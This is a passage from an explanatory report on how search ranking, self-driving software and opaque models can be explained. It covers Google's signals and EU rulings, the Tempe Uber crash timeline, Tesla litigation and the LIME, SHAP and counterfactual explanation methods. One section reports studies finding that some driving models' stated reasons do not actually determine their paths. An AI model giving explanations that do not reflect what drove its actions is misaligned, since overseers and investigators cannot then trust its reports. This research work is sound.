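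Kim said that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, which come from neural networks. If anything breaks, they know what to fix. For a hand-crafted signal, engineers might choose an S-shaped curve to convert a measurement into a score, and then decide at what threshold the score should start to climb. They don't pick every number themselves, though. For most signals they use regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers that best fit data such as page content, clicks and the judgments of people whom Google hires to rate results.

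Kim considered this a big advantage over Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, relies on more complex machine-learned functions that are harder to repair. That is a Google engineer's opinion of a competitor, but a separate score for each signal does make it easier to find the cause of a bad ranking. Google's search once reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur", and its engineers had to change the ranking so that reliable pages came first.

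A Google engineer could probably give the baking site's owner a useful answer by looking up the site in the debugging window, but Google doesn't show these scores to outsiders. Much of what users can't learn about search is therefore information that Google chooses to withhold, just as Uber withholds passenger fares from its drivers.

### Where Google's own insight is weaker

Neural networks are harder to interpret, even for the people who build them. RankEmbed, one of Google's main learned signals, turns the query and each page into lists of numbers. To score a page, it multiplies each number in the query's list by the number in the same position in the page's list, then adds the results. If the query's list is (2, 1), a page with the list (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and a page with the list (1, 4) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6.

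This sum is as simple as the one for pages A and B, but its numbers have no names such as "links" or "clicks". They were set in training so that queries would score highly with relevant pages. An engineer can see that RankEmbed scored the first page higher, but can't easily explain why in terms that would help the owner of the second. Nayak said that RankEmbed is extremely fast and works well on common queries, but can do poorly on rare ones. Rare queries also produce few clicks, so Google has less evidence for correcting mistakes on them.

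Google has tried to limit this loss of insight. Nayak testified in 2023 that it used the outputs of neural networks as additional signals, rather than letting the networks determine the whole ranking. Engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts resembling traditional signals, and that combining learned and traditional signals gave better results. Kim described eDeepRank, a system meant to make learned signals more transparent in this way, but didn't know much about how it works. Neither engineer gave evidence of how accurately the parts reflect what the network computes.

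The part of the system that people can read may also be shrinking. Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking its search technology from the ground up, with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in a more prominent role.

AI-written answers are even harder to explain than ranked results. AI Overviews are summaries that appear with the search results. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Mode as a separate tab in which a model splits a question into many related searches and writes a single answer with links. Ranking scores could help explain which pages those searches found, but not why the model relied on one page and ignored another. The links beside an answer don't show this either, because a page can support a sentence without being the reason the model wrote it.

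These answers now reach many people. Google said in May 2026 that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, PPC Land reported. In October 2026 it still accounted for only 6.8 percent of searches, according to data from the analytics company Similarweb cited in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

In November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). A few days later, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had stopped displaying the model's name at the top of AI Mode. Users who get a different answer to the same question a week later can no longer check there whether the model has changed.

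### Google's reasons for secrecy

Google's main argument for secrecy is that spammers would exploit whatever it revealed. In an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote, "Fighting spam depends on obscurity." She gave the example of spammers who buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content with spam. If they could see Google's spam scores, they could choose sites that Google considered low-risk.

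Past abuse of search engines supports this argument. Google treated links from other pages as a sign of quality, and advertisers built large websites full of useless content to attract search traffic and show ads. Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response.

But Google has also used disclosure to improve the web. As more people searched on phones, it told website developers that it would favour mobile-friendly sites in those searches, which gave them a reason to adapt. Sites could benefit only by doing something their visitors needed. Disclosure is much more dangerous when a signal is easier to fake than to earn. Publishing a list of sites with low spam scores could do a lot of harm, while telling the baking-site owner that her pages load too slowly would do little.

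Leaked internal documents included the names of some parts of Google's ranking system, but Kim said they were not enough on their own to reconstruct it, because they didn't include the curves and thresholds. If so, Google could name the main factors behind a result without revealing its formula. Unlimited explanations of individual results would be riskier, since a spammer could submit many slightly different pages and work out the thresholds from the explanations. Google could reduce that risk by limiting how many explanations each site gets and leaving out exact scores.

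Google also fears that rivals will copy its work. Reid said that handing data to competitors would cause "immediate and irreparable harm", and Kim said that the right thresholds were difficult to find but would be easy to work out from the data. Nayak argued that competitors don't need the signals because they could train a model to imitate Google's results, and that just hundreds of queries with their results would be enough to approximate certain signals. His argument supports withholding large amounts of data from competitors, but it weakens the case for hiding signals from site owners. If rivals can learn so much from public results, a short explanation to one publisher reveals little more.

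Authorities in the United States and Europe have decided that Google must share some of this data with competitors despite the risk of copying. The American court's judgment requires Google to give qualified competitors information about the pages in its index, including spam scores, and some of the user data behind its ranking models. Google has appealed. The European Commission adopted a decision on sharing search data on 16 July 2026, according to PPC Land. Google must first alter the data to protect users from being identified, the Commission says. Both orders are meant to help competing search engines, and the baking-site owner would not learn from either one why her recipe is on page three.

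### What searchers and site owners are told

Google gives site owners more information than searchers, but both get far less than its engineers.

| Who | What Google shows them | What they still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Results, labels on advertisements, links beside AI answers | Why one result is above another |
| Site owner | Clicks and average position, penalties imposed by reviewers, announcements of major updates | The page's scores, or why it fell when no reviewer was involved |
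| Google engineer | Scores for each signal and comparisons between results | Why a neural network produced its score |

Google also publishes the 160-page guidelines that its human raters use to judge results. They describe in general terms what Google wants its search engine to do, but not how it weighs ranking signals.

Google's John Mueller, when asked whether site owners should act on a named search update, said that naming it was "primarily transparency for site owners", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Announces Search Updates For Transparency, Actionable Updates Get Blog Posts*. Google publishes any practical advice separately. An owner whose traffic collapses after an update may therefore learn when the ranking changed, but not what was wrong with the page.

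In August 2026 Google began showing some AI Overviews fully expanded on desktop computers, which pushed the ordinary links further down. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, noted that Google had not officially announced the change. By the beginning of December, Google was adding data on AI clicks to Search Console, giving site owners some information about AI results.

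### Proving self-preferencing from the results page

Outsiders can sometimes show that a ranking is unfair without seeing the formula. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had broken this rule. It fined the company €460 million, according to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The total in that title includes a separate fine over Google's app store.

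To establish a breach, the Commission had to show that Google displayed its own distinct service with the search results, that other companies offered similar services there, and that Google treated its own more favourably. According to PPC Land, the Commission identified nine such services, including flight and hotel search, translation and games such as solitaire. It defined ranking broadly, to cover how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it.

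Anyone could observe much of the unequal treatment by running a search. Google's shopping results had a preview page with prices, ratings and delivery costs, and a Products tab at the top of the screen, while no individual competitor had its own tab. Buttons on local business listings opened Google Maps, but competing services had no comparable link to their own interactive maps.

The Commission also used its power to demand records, sending Google four requests for information in 2024, and examined the company's annual compliance reports. In the 2025 and 2026 reports, Google confirmed that it had made no further changes to the measures it introduced in March 2024.

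Google argued that these features were part of its search engine, not distinct services, because search results can take any format. It also said the Commission needed evidence of how people actually used them. The Commission judged each feature by what people could do with it, such as filtering and comparing offers. When Google objected that nobody had proved any harm, the Commission replied that the law did not require such proof. The decision therefore establishes that Google gave its own services more prominence, but not how much business its competitors lost.

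This approach would do little for the baking-site owner, because Google doesn't own the magazine that outranks her. Her lower position alone isn't evidence of unfairness. She would have to show that her page deserved a higher one, and for that she would need to know much more about how Google scored both pages. The decision also leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google has made proposals for applying its principles to them, and in July the European Commission said talks would continue.

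### The site reputation dispute

A second European case began with penalties that Google's reviewers imposed by hand. In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse", which means placing outside content on a trusted website so that it ranks higher than it would elsewhere. One example is a section of discount coupons that another company supplies to a newspaper's website. If a reviewer found a breach, Google could demote the section containing the outside content.

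Publishers complained that Google was punishing legitimate business under its spam policy. Sponsored sections and product reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organisations, and a penalty could remove them from search almost overnight, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. Google said it needed the policy to protect users from deceptive content.

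These penalties, which Google calls manual actions, are easier to challenge than a fall caused by the ranking formula. Google notifies the site owner in Search Console, so the owner knows that a reviewer has acted and under which rule. Google also explains how to have a penalty removed. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), it said that hiding the offending content from its search engine was not enough, and the owner also had to reply to the notice and explain what had changed.

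The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation abuse policy in November 2025, and by May 2026 Google had offered to adjust the policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). In *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google announced that from 30 August manual actions would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site there, so that over time the section ranks independently. Site owners still receive notices and can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible sites can then take a dispute to mediation.

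PYMNTS reports in *Google Adjusts Search Rankings in Europe Amid EU Scrutiny* (2026) that an EU spokesman welcomed the change and that the Commission plans to monitor how it works in practice. The change may help publishers less than it appears to. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a section that loses the benefit of its host's reputation could rank as low as one that Google has demoted. Google hasn't said how long it takes to separate a section from its host's reputation, or what the owner would see while it happens. European publishers may now face a gradual decline that is harder to trace than an abrupt penalty.

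Because manual actions still apply outside Europe, publishers can also now investigate a penalty by comparing the same page's position in searches from Berlin and Boston. A large gap that opened just after a notice arrived would be good evidence of the penalty's effect. A small difference would prove little, because Google adjusts results by location anyway.

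## How driving systems turn sensor data into steering and braking, and what can be reconstructed after a crash

Investigators cannot repeat a crash, so they have to work from what the car recorded. How much they can learn from it depends on how the driving software is built. In a modular design, separate programs pass results to one another in a fixed order, and engineers can read each result. In an end-to-end model, one trained network turns sensor input directly into a driving path or controls.

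### Six stages in a modular system

| Stage | What it works out | What it can leave in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Where there is an object | Sensor readings, with the object's position and the time |
| Classify | What kind of object it is | A label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle" |
| Track | Which detections belong to the same object | Its past positions and speed |
| Predict | Where the object will go | One or more predicted paths |
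| Plan | What path and speed the car should follow | The chosen plan |
| Control | How hard to steer, brake or accelerate | The commands, and how the car responded |

Each stage relies on the ones before it, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and then a dangerous plan. If the car logged every stage, an investigator can trace the error back to where it began.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

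On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing automated driving, not the driver assistance sold to motorists. The software did all the driving on a route Uber had mapped in advance, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained Uber's data for the whole trip. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

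| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Started a new history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept the label |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Dropped the history at each switch |
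| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Started a new history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept the label |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

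The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked after it.

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate her speed. Suppose a car detects an object 7 metres to the left of its path and, a second later, 5.6 metres to the left. The object is approaching at 1.4 metres a second and will reach the car's path in four seconds. If the software relabels the object at the second sighting and treats it as new, it has only one position, which could equally be that of a parked car.

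The software also assigned a typical goal to most kinds of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Its predictions for Herzberg were therefore wrong even when her label briefly stayed the same, as it did 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continuously labelled that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

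### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the safety driver could take over. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

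After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within Uber's limits, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, but the software had detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

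Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. It was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so full braking might not have prevented the impact, but it would have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

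The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for rarely checking on its safety drivers, although the company had cameras in the cars.

Investigators could give this account because the software had named stages and Uber handed over the records from each stage. The planning record shows that the car slowed from 44 to 39 mph just before the impact because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction. Without that record, the drop in speed would have looked like a late reaction to Herzberg. The NTSB's timeline lists every label the software assigned, but not what in the sensor readings made it switch from "vehicle" to "other" and back.

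Uber also learned from the account what to repair. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### One network from camera to controls

Engineers usually train an end-to-end model on recordings of people driving. The model learns to predict the driver's recorded steering and braking from the camera images. Nobody has to label pedestrians in the images or program the model to treat them as important.

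Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, described the company's approach in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He said Tesla had once used a modular design because it was much easier to debug, but found it very hard to write down what people want from a driver. For example, if a car can avoid a puddle only by moving into the oncoming lane, an engineer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the lane change, while a model can learn the trade-off from human drivers. He also argued that a modular system loses information between stages. For instance, a perception program that labels an object "bicycle" may not pass on how uncertain the label was.

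The drawback is that an end-to-end model may have no stage at which anyone can find a mistake in how it classified an object. If such a model had driven the car in Tempe, it might never have produced a label for Herzberg, right or wrong. Investigators would have had the images, the car's movements and millions of intermediate numbers like the 0.37 in the earlier example. Elluswamy said that 30 seconds of input can amount to two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network must reduce to about two, for the next steering and acceleration. With so much input, a model can easily learn to rely on something that only happens to accompany the right action.

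Companies can combine the two designs. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in Understanding AI, describes three large modules in Waymo's driverless taxis. One locates individual objects, another interprets the whole scene, and a third uses both results to choose what to do. Waymo trains all three together, using errors in the final driving decision to adjust the first two modules as well. Its engineers can still check separately whether the first module found every object in a scene. That check may be limited, because the article suggests that the module describes each object partly in learned numbers that have no names.

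### What engineers can still learn from an end-to-end model

Engineers can train a network to output information such as the positions of other cars, traffic lights and road edges alongside its driving commands. They can also replay recorded input through the network, or change the input and see whether the commands change.

In the earlier example of a car that braked under a bridge, an auxiliary output might show an obstacle where there was only a shadow. To test whether the shadow mattered, engineers could remove it from the recorded images and run the same software again. If the software no longer triggered braking, the shadow had made the difference, though engineers still wouldn't know what the network had classified it as. The test requires the original images and the exact software version, and an edit that made the images look unnatural could itself change the result.

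Elluswamy said Tesla uses a second network to generate realistic video for such tests. In one example, engineers took a case in which the car had passed too close to a pedestrian and ran newer software on it. The newer software handled the case better by moving aside earlier, but the test did not show why the old software had failed. In another example, they altered a recording so that a vehicle cut across the car's path.

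Many cars display the vehicles and pedestrians around them, but the display may not show what the car is responding to. Drivers may assume that it does. In a modular system, the drawings could come from the same list of objects that the planner uses, but in an end-to-end model, they can come from a different branch of the network than the driving commands.

Suppose the two branches share a layer containing the numbers 4 and 1. The display branch draws a pedestrian whenever the first number is above 3, and the driving branch sets the brakes using only the second. The screen correctly shows a pedestrian, but the pedestrian has no effect on the braking. Real branches share far more information, so the drawings are often a useful clue. But the car may still fail to respond to an object that the screen shows correctly, and the network may have detected objects that the screen doesn't show.

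### What is publicly known about Tesla's system

Tesla has said that its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras and a single large neural network. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said the network can also produce auxiliary outputs and explanations of its decisions in words, but that only the control actions matter in the car.

His talk, a company presentation, gave no measurements of how closely the auxiliary outputs or explanations match what determines the driving. He also did not say how Tesla produces the drawings on its screens, how often customers' cars use written reasoning, or which internal outputs a car saves after a crash.

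NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the failure of Tesla's FSD software to warn drivers when its cameras can't see well. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined.

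### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models write a reason, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", before they choose a path. One of them, Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent movements, writes a short explanation linking the scene to a decision, and then plans about six seconds of driving. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reason and the path, and reported that this improved consistency by 37 percent. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in road tests.

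These sentences look like the case explanations that motorists want, but they are faithful only if they report what produced the path, which they can't do in some designs. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models that produce the text and the path from the same visual information, without the path depending on the text.

Good answers about a scene don't show how a system decides to steer or brake either. *LingoQA*, co-written by Alex Kendall, chief executive of the self-driving company Wayve, tests how well models answer questions about driving. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLADriveBench* that it grades the answers against reference answers and does not measure how they relate to the driving.

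A better test is to change the stated reason, keep everything else the same and see whether the path changes. Nguyen and colleagues, who work at Uber's AV Labs, did this in a driving simulator. They first studied ORION, a model whose stated intentions usually matched its driving. Inserting a reason that ORION had written while braking shortened the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres). The text's effect on the driving therefore didn't depend on its meaning. ORION's reasons and actions matched because both responded to the same images.

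Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, gave the opposite result. It slowed down on an empty road when the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian or a car, and planned to go farther when they inserted an instruction to accelerate. With the false report of a car, it had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds than without it.

That makes its reasons more informative, but also more dangerous when they are wrong. The researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and told the model that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a parked car that blocked the lane, probably because the car was so prominent in the images.

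*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason had no measurable influence on its path in any test. Contradictory instructions, from emergency braking to aggressive acceleration, produced nearly identical paths. The simulator used by Nguyen and colleagues may explain much of the disagreement between their results and these. Nvidia trained the model on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues say that unfamiliar simulated images probably made it rely more on the text, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

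In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) got an intermediate result using recordings of real driving. They changed the decision in the stated reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. To allow for the effect of new wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5's path moved by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved when they blanked out the cameras. For two other models, ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler generally had more effect than changing what it said.

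Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The test may understate Alpamayo's consistency because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended, so a car that nudged left within its lane on a right-hand bend could count as going right. AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove that its stated reasons determined its driving, since ORION's reasons also matched its driving without determining it.

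The researchers then edited objects out of the images. The models stopped mentioning the removed objects, so their stated reasons did respond to the scene, but the new path did not always match the new reason. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an earlier finding that small image changes could make Alpamayo-R1 drive into a collision while its stated reason stayed the same.

Developers are trying to strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasons and the path it chooses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for faithful reasons as well as accurate paths. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car is driving, whether the reason and the path agree. This check could catch a car that accelerates after outputting a plan to stop, but ORION would often pass the check. For now, an investigator should treat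 a stated reason as a lead to test, not as a record of why the car acted.

### Who holds the evidence: Benavides v. Tesla

Even a detailed record is useless to people who can't get it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing near the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

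Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla, which said it did not have key data about the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had recovered a chip from the car, and that they hired a hacker known as greentheonly to decode it. He found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" within moments of the crash, according to an extract from the Post's report in FlowingData (2025). Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers.

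According to Particle.news' *Tesla Hit With $243 Million Verdict*, jurors saw a reconstruction based on the snapshot, which indicated that the system had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away while plotting a path through the parked Tahoe. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The evidence therefore covered what the system had detected and planned as well as the driver's inattention.

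Tesla blamed the driver and said its systems do not replace human control. Its lawyer Joel Smith admitted that the company had been "clumsy" with the data but denied that it had hidden anything, ITC.ua reported.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to an analysis published by Marquette Law School, the main arguments about the design were that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for or done enough to keep drivers attentive, and suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data may have been relevant to the punitive damages. Jurors did not have to explain how much weight they gave the snapshot, so nobody knows whether they would have decided differently without it.

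Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the judgment, and it lists the case as pending.

Crash data can also support the manufacturer's account. In Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot had been on, and the victim's family sued Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

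The Key Largo crash happened before Tesla switched to an end-to-end network. After a similar crash today, investigators might find a list of detected objects only if the car had produced one as an auxiliary output and saved it. They would then have to establish whether those detections had influenced the driving.

### What event recorders must keep

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of information around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. US rules do not require cars to have one, but they set minimum standards for cars that do. In December 2024, NHTSA increased the required recording time before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and the recording frequency from two readings a second to ten. It gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Under a 2015 law, the data belong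 to the car's owner or lessee.

These rules do not require a recorder to store what the driving software detected, predicted or planned, so they would not have produced the Tempe timeline or the Key Largo snapshot. A standard recorder in Tempe would have shown the car slowing before the impact, but not that it was preparing to turn right.

The European Union has required event recorders in all new cars since July 2024. A separate United Nations regulation, which the EU and many other countries apply, requires cars with Level 3 lane-keeping systems to log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or has a serious failure. This log can help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but it does not have to include the objects the system detected or the reason for its manoeuvre.

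## Methods for explaining an opaque model, and how far they can be trusted

If a model is too complex to read, its operator can only explain a decision after the fact, even with complete records. An invented example shows what four common methods of doing this can and can't offer.

A ride-hailing company gives every booking a fraud score between 0 and 1 and blocks any that score above 0.5. Its model bases the score on two warning signs, a new phone and a foreign payment card.

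| Warning signs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | Accepted |
| New phone only | 0.3 | Accepted |
| Foreign card only | 0.3 | Accepted |
| Both | 0.9 | Blocked |

The company blocks a tourist who has both, and she asks why. Anyone with this table could tell her that the model flags the combination as suspicious, and that neither sign alone would have been enough. But a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs would need a table of more than a billion rows, so the operator has to summarise.

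### LIME: a simpler stand-in

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one decision by approximating how the model behaves on similar cases. It makes many altered copies of the case, with some features removed, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This produces a short list of features, each with a number showing how strongly it raised or lowered the output. LIME needs no access to the model's parameters, so an outsider can use it if the operator lets them run the model.

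LIME can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of them about atheism. The model would probably have failed on posts from other sources.

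For the tourist's booking, LIME would try to fit a formula that adds a fixed amount for each warning sign. If all four rows of the table counted equally, the best fit would be:

score = 0.075 + 0.35 × new phone + 0.35 × foreign card

This gives 0.775 for both signs, but the model's real score is 0.9. If LIME gave almost no weight to the row with neither sign, because it differs most from the tourist's case, the amount for each sign would rise to nearly 0.6. An engineer chooses how quickly the weights fall as rows differ more from the tourist's case, so two engineers could give the tourist different numbers for the same decision.

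Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist if the model's behaviour changes sharply near the case. LIME can estimate how well its formula fits, and an operator could show that estimate with the explanation. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, so two runs can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty. Mittelstadt notes that such a formula describes only part of the model, so the tourist's explanation might be wrong for the next passenger.

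### Shapley values: dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The method starts from a baseline score, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each addition changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and gives each input its average change:

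credit for i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs added before input i, and f is the model's score with only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two warning signs can be added in only two orders. If the new phone comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, a change of 0.1. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 0.6. Its credit is the average of the two changes, 0.35. The foreign card also gets 0.35, and the two credits add up to the whole rise of 0.7.

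The arithmetic is right, but the equal credits hide the most important fact about the decision, which is that neither sign alone would have triggered the block. Compare a second model that simply adds 0.35 for each sign:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither sign | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score with one sign | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Score with both signs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each sign | 0.35 | 0.35 |
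| What would unblock the booking | Removing either sign | Removing both signs |

The second model would block anyone with a new phone, whatever card they used. A tourist who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell which model had blocked her, or whether going back to her old phone would help.

When a model only adds up separate parts, as in the earlier comparison of two web pages by text, links and clicks, Shapley values recover those parts exactly. Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that give each input a single credit, only Shapley values meet three reasonable conditions: the credits add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But a single credit for each input can't show that two inputs matter only in combination.

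Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so SHAP software usually estimates the credits from a sample of groups. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases, often ignoring how the inputs are related. The model might then score an impossible passenger who opened an account yesterday and has taken 400 trips. The baseline is normally the average score over a set of background cases, so an operator that chose different cases would get different credits.

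### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The operator supplies a case and a desired result, and a program searches for the smallest change to the case that would produce that result. Wachter and colleagues, writing with EU data protection law in mind, wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change next time.

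For the tourist, the explanation could be "We would have accepted this booking from your usual phone" or "We would have accepted it with a card from this country." Both are true, and either is more useful to her than two credits of 0.35. Anyone who can run the model can easily check them by making the change and looking at the new score. Removing the shadow from the braking car's recorded images is the same kind of test.

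A decision can have several true counterfactual explanations, and it is hard to choose among them. There is no general rule for deciding whether a different phone is a smaller change than a different card. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals that reflect what they can realistically change. An operator that gives only one can pick the least embarrassing. For example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, without mentioning that she would also have got it with a different postcode.

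A counterfactual explanation describes only how the model behaves, so it can be correct even if the model's rule is foolish. It can also help fraudsters, because one who asks why the company blocked a booking learns which warning sign to remove. An operator therefore has better grounds for withholding such explanations in fraud detection than in setting drivers' pay.

### Heat maps over images

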